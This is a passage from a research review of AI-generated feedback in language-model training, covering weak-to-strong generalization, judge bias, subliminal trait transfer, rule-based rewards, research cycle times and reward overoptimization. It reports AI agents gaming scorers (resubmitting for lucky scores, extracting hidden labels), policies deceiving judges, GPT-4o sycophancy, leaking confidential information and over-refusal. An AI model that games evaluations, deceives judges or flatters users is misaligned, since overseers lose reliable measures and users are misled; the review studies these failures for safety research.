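The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

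where the ceiling is the performance of the copy with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely copied its teacher would score 0.

Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always beat their teachers. Their explanation is that a large model has already learned much about the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which part of that knowledge to use. A teacher's mistakes may also be hard to copy, and larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students did.

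The gain depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On the task that matters most here, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

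Some simple changes helped, though no method worked on every task. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher, raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the size gap between student and teacher was widest. Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped on chess but not on preference prediction.

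Training longer on the weak labels can make the student less accurate. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often peaked before it had gone through the data once, then dropped as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long, based on theoretical bounds that depend mainly on the teacher's quality and the training objective.

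In a recent Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set the problem of teaching a 4-billion-parameter student model to predict chat preferences using a teacher with half a billion parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

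This shows that far better methods exist, at least for these models. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each pair. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the method moves the label towards the student's initial prediction. Another keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the student already represents them. Both methods depend on the student having already learned a good deal.

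These results call for caution, partly because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, though they never saw the correct labels. Those labels therefore guided the search for a method, and nobody would have them for a task that people can't check. The methods also don't always transfer. The team tried two of them on mathematics and code. One worked on both, but the other failed on code, where the student's first guesses were poor. The 0.78 method gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise, when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's judgment too crudely by having it answer only A or B, and that a better prompt would have drawn out more. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* found that reward models trained on weak labels can also lose their advantage on unfamiliar preference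 data.

### People as the weaker teacher

Every limit on a weak AI judge has a counterpart for human raters. A rater without medical training who compares two answers about drug doses is a weak teacher in Burns's sense, and may well choose the answer that sounds more confident. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, and argue that people could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run or did what the user asked.

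That is an argument, not a measurement, but it fits two earlier results. People overlooked many errors in model-written summaries, and Skywork's annotators achieved little without search engines or AI tools.

Even experts may no longer be better than the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop training methods that reduce failures such as deception. Their methods did worse than the best ones from Claude agents. The comparison used a benchmark, so nobody had to judge the methods by reading them. The paper cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that without such a benchmark, flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed.

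Weak human supervision could work better or worse than Burns's experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues give two reasons to expect worse results. First, their student models may have found it hard to imitate the odd mistakes of the small models that taught them, whereas a future model trained on an enormous amount of human writing could easily learn to predict what a human rater would say, errors included. Second, the student models had seen plenty of human-level answers in pretraining, which made good performance easier to draw out. A model that surpasses people won't have seen superhuman answers. Results could be better because people can use tools, take their time and ask an AI assistant for help, which the small teacher models couldn't do.

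Sandwiching could settle whether human experts or AI judges are more reliable if both took the same test. The useful measurement would be how quickly each loses accuracy as the policy improves, since a judge that is more accurate at first may become less accurate than the other later.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a judge is. It also matters whether its errors are random. Suppose that two judges are each right about 75% of pairs. Judge A's errors are random, so a second attempt at the same pair is a fresh chance to get it right. Judge B is always wrong about 15% of pairs, say those in which the worse answer is longer, and right 88% of the time on the rest. A single label from either judge is equally good. The difference appears when a team takes a majority vote:

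| Labels per pair | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 11 | 97% | 85% |

Judge B cannot get past 85%, however many labels the team buys. The same thing happens in training even when each pair has only one label, because a reward model in effect averages over many similar pairs. Random errors largely cancel out, but the reward model learns the systematic ones.

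Real AI judges seem to behave partly like judge B. *Meta-Rewarding* used 11 judgements per response because averaging more gave similar or worse agreement with people. Averaging more explanations did not help in Lee's experiments either.

A group of human raters has an advantage over a single AI judge because their mistakes are partly independent. One rater may misread the question, another may be tired, and a third may know the subject. Asking one model three times doesn't provide the same variety. But people also share biases, which a larger group doesn't remove. For example, Lee's raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred flat refusals. Some disagreement between people also reflects different preferences rather than error.

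Xia and colleagues list three systematic biases that earlier research found in AI judges, and these are not equally easy to fix:

- **Position.** A judge may prefer the answer that comes first or second. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of the effect.
- **Length.** A judge may prefer longer answers. A team can choose shorter responses from among those with similar scores, as in meta-rewarding, but it then has to decide how much extra length is worth.
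- **Own style.** A judge may favour answers from models similar to itself. There is no equivalent of swapping the order, because style runs through the whole answer.

Self-preference is a particular problem when a model judges its own answers. They are all in its own style, so the bias can't favour one model over another, but it can still favour the answers most typical of the model. Using a judge from another developer may help, but less so if the two models learned from similar data or from each other's outputs. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy trained on AI labels may amplify the labeller's biases. If a related model then scores the policy, the amplified bias will look like an improvement.

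An inexpensive way to check a judge for bias is to have several models reword the same answer and ask the judge to compare the versions. Because the content is the same, a consistent preference for one model's wording is bias. Xia and colleagues point out that simply mixing in some human labels does not generally correct such biases, so their method subtracts the judge's measured error instead.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

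A team can at least compare a judge's labels with people's choices, but model-written examples and documents can carry traits that no reader would notice. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) describes a 2025 demonstration of this by Cloud and colleagues, who called it subliminal learning. A teacher model with a behavioural trait produced data unrelated to the trait, such as number sequences. A student model fine-tuned on that data still picked up the trait, provided that both models came from the same base model.

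That condition may not offer much protection. Dixit also cites 2026 work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model was prompted to have a trait and passed it to models from other families through an ordinary instruction dataset. Paraphrasing the whole dataset did not stop the transfer.

Dixit's own experiment, from July 2026, concerns data for training agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each training example contained the instruction for one task, the tool calls and their results, but no written reasoning. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 examples at a time, then ran each resulting model through an invented workplace scenario 1,000 times and counted how often it leaked confidential information.

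| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Gemini records that include harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

Claude and Gemini had the same tasks and the same instructions to write harmless records, so the 4.5-point difference between them must come from how each model wrote the records. The difference is about three standard errors, so chance in the sampling of test runs is unlikely to explain it. Claude also scored the test, but a Gemini judge found a similar gap.

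The last two rows of the table are more worrying for anyone who relies on filtering. Removing every harmful action made almost no difference, while records that were harmless from the start did much less damage. Telling Gemini to include harm evidently also affected how it wrote the other steps, and filtering left those in place. Dixit could not tell whether the effect was in the wording of the tool calls or in their choice and order.

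The evidence is still narrow. Dixit used one student model and one version of the leaking scenario, and small changes to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot. Blackmail rates in the same test suite were close to zero for both sets of harmless records, with no meaningful difference between them. The rise from 4.6% also can't all be due to hidden traits, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

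No arm of the experiment used human-written records, so it does not show that human data would have been safer. It also does not show that traits can pass through preference labels, which contain none of the judge's own writing. A team that trains on model-written examples should test each candidate generator by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a small sample of its output and comparing how the copies behave, because reading the samples may reveal nothing.

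## How long one research cycle takes

Fine-tuning a copy of the model to check a data generator takes time, and so does testing an AI judge against human judgments. A team that saves three weeks on labels may spend some of that time checking them. Measuring the total time AI supervision saves therefore requires following a whole research cycle.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a typical fault in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. When annotators at OpenAI ranked replies to messages about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. A developer who wants to correct this has six steps to go through:

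| Step | What AI supervision shortens | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change the objective | Very little | People have to agree on what a good reply is, for instance when the user's country is unknown |
| Write instructions or a rubric | Training the annotators | Writing precise rules, and labelling some examples to test them on |
| Obtain labels | Days or weeks of work become hours | Finding prompts that cover the new policy |
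| Train | Reward-model training, if the judge scores responses directly | Reinforcement learning, which a large judge can even slow down |
| Evaluate | Grading test responses, if the team trusts an AI grader | Expert testing and trials with users |
| Find the fault | Rescoring old responses under a revised prompt | Working out whether the rule, the data or the training caused it |

Instructions usually take several attempts to get right, whether humans or an AI model provide the feedback. Mu and colleagues describe auditing a sample of the annotators' labels each week to find gaps in the instructions. They had asked for "diverse" responses to each prompt and had to clarify what that meant after collection had started. An AI judge also applies instructions incorrectly, so the team labelled some examples itself, ran the judge on them, looked at the mistakes and edited the prompt, often several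 times. The main difference is that a better prompt corrects all the existing AI labels at once, whereas a team may have to replace human labels.

### Changing a policy by editing rules

Mu and colleagues designed their method for a chatbot whose safety policy changes from time to time. They start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, then add a second reward for following the policy.

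They first break the policy into propositions, which are short statements that are true or false of a response, such as "it contains a brief apology" or "it criticises the user". Rules then specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. A request for criminal advice calls for a short, firm refusal. A message about self-harm calls for a gentler refusal that acknowledges how the user feels, and a request to classify hateful text calls for a proper answer.

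During reinforcement learning, a language model acts as grader and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

where r is the helpfulness reward, each φ is the probability of one proposition or combination of propositions, and each w is a weight. There are about 20 weights for each type of request. To set them, the team takes pairs in which the rules rank response a above response b and minimises

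loss = max(0, 1 + R(x, b) − R(x, a))

which is zero once a leads by at least 1 point.

This could correct the hotline fault as follows, using invented numbers. The reward model gives 0.9 to a reply with the US number and 0.4 to an equally kind reply without it. The team adds the proposition "gives a phone number that works in only one country", and the grader puts its probability at 0.95 for the first reply and 0.05 for the second. With a weight of −1, the totals are −0.05 and 0.35. The better reply now leads by only 0.4, so the loss is 0.6. With a weight of −2, the totals are −1.0 and 0.3, and the loss is zero.

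Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model writes four responses to use in the pairs, including an ideal one and some with deliberate faults. Humans labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts. The grader has to be a strong model. On those 518 responses, the largest model judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the next largest only 74.8%.

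To test the method, Mu and colleagues trained three policies comparable in size to GPT-4. One had only helpfulness feedback, one also had safety labels from annotators with several months' experience of similar work, and one had the rules. Researchers on the team then graded the responses without knowing which policy wrote them:

| Training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 score |
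|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The rules scored highest on it, but their lead over helpfulness feedback alone is only slightly larger than its standard error. The policy trained on helpfulness feedback alone, with no safety training, also beat the one trained with human labels. F1 counts a needless refusal as equal to a harmful answer, which not every developer would do. The policy trained with human labels was the safest, including on a larger test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where 99.8% of its responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the rules.

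Another experiment in the paper more closely resembles a real change of policy. The team added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, without relabelling any data. For a medium-sized policy model, the F1 score rose from 87.7 to 94.2. The test used the rules' own propositions, which probably inflated the gain, but the result suggests that a team can override old labels without replacing them.

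This works for behaviour that is easy to put into rules. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder for something like essay quality, and suggest using rules for the parts one can specify and human preferences for the rest.

### The same change under three methods

The durations below, in working days, are assumptions rather than figures from a published project. They are for a team that wants to change how its model refuses one kind of request and needs several thousand new comparisons. In this example, the first attempt has a fault, as first attempts usually do.

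| Step | Human comparisons | AI comparisons | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the new policy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Write and test the instructions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Obtain labels | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Train the reward model or fit the weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run reinforcement learning | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Find the fault | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct the instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
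| Replace the affected labels | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrain and evaluate again | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 41 | 26 | 24 |

AI labels cut the project from about eight weeks to five. This reduction is useful but far smaller than the change from "months to days" that Sarr describes. Most of the remaining time goes to steps that are the same in every column.

The ratio depends on how long those other steps take. If the model is small and the tests are automatic, so that reinforcement learning and evaluation together take one day instead of seven, the totals fall to 29, 14 and 12 days, and AI labels make the cycle more than twice as fast. For a very large model with slow safety testing, AI labels shorten the cycle by only a small fraction.

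A team can also save time by finding faults earlier. Mu and colleagues' first policy trained with human safety labels refused every safe request in their test set. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal as a bad response, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The team discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished. Comparing the reward model's average scores for refusals and helpful answers would have exposed it beforehand. This check works whether humans or an AI made the labels.

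To repair the mistake, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the poorer responses to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained. They say that correcting such a mistake is generally much faster with rules than with human data. That is plausible, but this repair needed no new annotation, so it avoided the slowest part of the human cycle.

### Cycle times on record

Much of the case for faster cycles is based on reasoning rather than measured times. Bai and colleagues gave shorter iteration time as one of four motives for Constitutional AI but did not measure it. Mu and colleagues measured how long it took to fit the weights, but not how long a full cycle took under either method.

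Collecting human feedback can also be faster than "months" suggests. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human data. Meta collected human comparisons for Llama 2 (2023) in weekly batches. These teams already had trained annotators and working pipelines, and a batch is easier to produce under existing instructions than under new ones, so their pace doesn't prove that a changed objective takes only a week. But a developer with annotators on hand could plausibly halve the timeline's ten days for labels, which would reduce the total to 36 days.

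Released models change more slowly than experimental ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. Each update combined many small changes that the company had tested separately. Faster labelling would speed up those experiments more than the releases.

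### Agents that run the whole cycle

Some 2026 studies do report times for complete cycles, and these are very short. They automate the researcher's work as well as the labelling.

Chen and colleagues set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. An agent reads what the others have tried, proposes a training method, writes the code and trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the result, and the agent posts it for all five to see. A search lasts up to 48 hours and produces roughly 150 scored methods, so each agent completes a cycle about every hour and a half. Teams took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from the human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

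The cycles are short because the models are small, the training runs are brief and a program marks the results. Better AI labels explain little of this speed, since the rules banned the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and most of their methods trained the small model on its own outputs.

The team also ran a test closer to a developer's real work, giving Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. To keep cycles short, the agent could change only the training data. It tested over 50 solutions, nearly one an hour. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for 60 hours, but the agent was working directly towards this audit, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much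 more than ten failures.

In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, each training run took less than two hours, and the agents worked for about 800 hours in total. Giving each agent a different research direction made progress much faster. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, so running more agents doesn't necessarily lead to a wider range of ideas.

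### How speed can mislead

Short cycles let a team try more methods, and the one that scores best tends to look better than it is. Suppose a team's methods are all equally good and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 10 methods will then appear about 3 points better than the rest on average, and the best of 150 about 5 points better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their scores. A team can avoid it by retesting the winner on data not used to choose it.

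A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

With unlimited submissions, Wen's agents found cleverer tricks. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and tell from the score whether the new answer was correct, which let it work out hidden labels one at a time. Limiting submissions helped only with a very strict limit of about 10 over hundreds of hours. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks.

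Tuning can also fit a test too closely without any cheating or luck. When Chen's agents worked towards only one benchmark for a failure, the result did not generalise. The main experiments therefore used three to five benchmarks and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so that agents couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the best method for each of the ten failures still beat the untrained model on it.

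Even a good set of tests can miss a problem that nobody thought to measure, as happened with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Among other changes, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

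OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

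The new reward signal came from people, so AI feedback was not to blame. OpenAI does not describe a rushed schedule, but testing still fell behind because the company could add the signal before it had a test for the signal's most likely side effect. Faster labelling makes that easier to do, whether the labels come from a model or from a button under each answer. OpenAI's remedies, including tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users, make the cycle longer.

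### Can alignment research speed up as much?

AI is already speeding up other research at the leading labs. Some of the best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models now get better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (dates from Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings.

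The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure is 1.4 times if one includes models from other labs. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. The estimate also measures how fast models improve, not how long a research cycle takes. Progress could double because cycles are half as long, because each brings a larger gain or because more run at once.

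Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and some alignment tasks have them too. For example, a sycophancy test can check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and Chen's agents made good progress on such tests. But Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Testing a model may take longer than training it. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when a model works autonomously for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 day-long tasks. To be 95% confident that a new model fails less often than that, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. With 100 runs at a time, this takes a month, even if labelling and training take only an afternoon. Chen and colleagues therefore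 worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Other questions have no score at all. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a programme in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. The programme has to end with an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (hiding its own aims behind good behaviour). There is no answer key for that estimate, so agents can't improve it by trial and error as they can a benchmark score.

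This changes where human time is most useful. In Chen's experiments, starting the agents from an experienced researcher's idea made no difference to their performance. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied the creation of new benchmarks, found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Current agents were also not good enough at finding where another agent had cheated. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. A team that saves a month of labelling could spend part of that time testing for side effects of its next reward.

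## Drift between the policy and its reward during training

Testing a reward before training isn't enough, because training changes the responses the reward scores. A reward model learns from responses an early policy wrote. Suppose the longer responses in that data were usually better, so the reward model learned to favour length. This helps at first. But the policy soon writes longer responses than any in the data, and its score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped being useful.

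### How far a policy can follow its reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT because the experiments needed too many labels for people to provide. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

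The true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. Under reinforcement learning, the change in true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how quickly training pays off at first and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. The curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero:

d = exp(α/β − 1)

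Take α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 as invented values. The peak is then at d = e², or about 7.4, which is a divergence of about 55. These are the true rewards at different distances, in standard deviations of the gold score:

| Distance d | Change in true reward |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.44 |
| 20.1 | 0 |
| 25 | −0.55 |

At d = 20.1, the policy is no better than it was at the start of training. A team watching only the reward model's score would not notice, because that score tends to keep growing roughly in proportion to d.

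Larger reward models had a lower β, while α stayed about the same. In the example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.075 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 and doubles the true reward there, from 0.74 to 1.5. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using four times as many labels brought a substantial gain that could not be matched by training on the same labels four times, which brought no gain.

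A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at nearly the same distance, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner.

The experiment measures only the gap between the reward model and its labels. If raters choose responses that merely look good, the labels contain a further error that the curve does not include. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the law might not hold for policies that can.

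### Later tests of the law

The formula also describes methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true reward and found that the formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

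Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence (d² in Gao's notation), M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling, because the labels don't contain enough information. If p is 1, the ceiling is about 4.2σ with 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. A hundred times as many labels therefore raises it by only about a quarter.

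The team tested this with 600 to 300,000 labels, all from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than from people. The predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The team picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

The bound also assumes that the developer chose the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. It explains why labelling more of the same old responses helps so little, but it doesn't limit what the developer can gain by labelling new responses as the policy changes.

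### Fresh responses and fresh labels

A team can refresh the feedback by having people or an AI model label the current policy's responses at intervals and retraining the reward model each time. It can also drop the reward model and have an AI judge score each new response directly, as Lee and colleagues did.

| Remedy | What stays up to date | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New human labels each round | The labels and the reward model | Drift between rounds; errors that raters share |
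| Reward model retrained on new AI labels | The labels and the reward model | Drift between rounds; the judge's errors |
| Judge assesses every current response | The assessments | The judge's errors, which the policy can learn to exploit |

Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the value of retraining. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward rises by

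β d log k

In the earlier example, a policy that went to d = 20.1 in one round gained nothing. With two rounds it would gain 0.1 × 20.1 × log 2, or about 1.4. This estimate, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If it is roughly right, the first few refreshes matter most, since going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The weekly human labelling that Anthropic did in 2022 could then provide a good part of the benefit.

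Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, went much further and collected new labels at every training step. They used online DPO, with a language model comparing the current policy's responses. The policy was an extra-small PaLM 2 and the labeller a large one, on the same three tasks that Lee and colleagues used. Human raters compared this online version with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs:

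| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Raters also compared summaries from four policies at once. They chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the rest were ties. Sarr cites this result as evidence that synthetic methods solve distribution shift. The online policy wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to like, but it also scored higher among summaries of similar length.

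Online DPO differed from offline DPO in both its responses and the source of its labels. Other results in the paper help to separate the effects of the two.

RLAIF used the same large model to label old responses, and raters seldom chose its output. It also used a different training algorithm, so Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with RLAIF's fixed reward model as the labeller. According to another AI judge, this beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the version that used the large model directly. Feedback on new responses is therefore much less useful if it comes from a reward model trained on old ones.

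Online DPO's large advantage on summaries depended on a capable labeller as well as fresh responses. Human raters gave its summaries an average of 3.95 out of 5 with the large labeller, but 3.41 when the labeller was the same size as the policy. RLHF and offline DPO, which both used human labels on old responses, scored 3.38 and 3.46.

The experiment did not compare AI labels with fresh human labels, which would address the same drift. Guo and colleagues rejected that option because of its cost. They found that a policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, which takes 256,000 labelled pairs. At the 2023 prices from Lee's estimate, that many labels would cost about $172,000 from people and $15,000 from GPT-4, while a cheaper model at 1.2 cents per label would cost about $3,000. Human labellers would also have to keep pace with the training run. The experiment therefore supports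 AI labels as an affordable way to get continuous feedback, but it doesn't show that they are better than human labels on the same responses.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, later had the judge score responses instead of choosing between two. Its scores agreed with people more often than its choices did. The policies trained on these scores beat both Guo's method and online versions of RLHF, though a language model again judged the final comparison.

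Another option is to update the judge during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy and the regular judge, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 occasionally gives written feedback to improve the judging. The study counts how many of these expert assessments each method needs. If the number is low enough, a human expert could plausibly replace Opus.

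### Policies that learn to fool a fixed judge

An off-the-shelf judge doesn't become outdated in the way a reward model does, but it still overrates some responses, and reinforcement learning makes those responses more common.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on school mathematics problems, where the true answers are known. The judge saw a problem and a solution but no answer key, and said whether the final answer was correct. Wang trained two small policies against several judges, making 12 combinations in all. These are four of them, before training and after 150 steps:

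| Judge (parameters) | Policy (parameters) | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any of the 12 combinations. To test whether the judge was limiting accuracy, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger policy then gained about 5 points, so the judge had probably limited its improvement. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with this perfect reward, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is not evidence about that judge's quality. However, it collapsed under the weakest judge and not with the perfect reward, which suggests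 that the weakest judge caused the collapse.

The accepted errors could be ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Within a model family, the policy fooled larger judges less, but size predicted this poorly across families. Wang tested three judges from different developers, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against the smaller policy. The share of wrong answers they caught fell by 37%, 67% and 85%. A team therefore can't assume that a judge much larger than the policy is safe.

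Wang's models were small and trained without a KL penalty. Exploitation doesn't always occur, either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which also used questions with an answer key, found no inflated scores over 100 steps.

Runs may differ partly because a policy can exploit a weakness only if it comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge rigged to accept any answer without the usual box around it. One policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. Before a long run, a team could sample the policy's responses and look for wrong ones that the judge accepts, starting with the most common patterns. A short run without exploitation is weak evidence that a judge is sound, since the policy may not have found a flaw yet.

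A second judge may not detect that a policy is exploiting its reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold-standard judge by deceiving it instead of answering well. An 8-billion-parameter policy did this even though the gold-standard judge was a 120-billion-parameter model whose instructions included warnings against such tricks. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a creative writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 scored, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

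This is worse than the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, because here the gold score kept rising, whereas in their experiments it fell and revealed the problem. Earlier work that Aouad and colleagues cite found that using several reward models and scoring cautiously where they disagree reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. People therefore need to read some of the current policy's highest-scoring responses throughout training.

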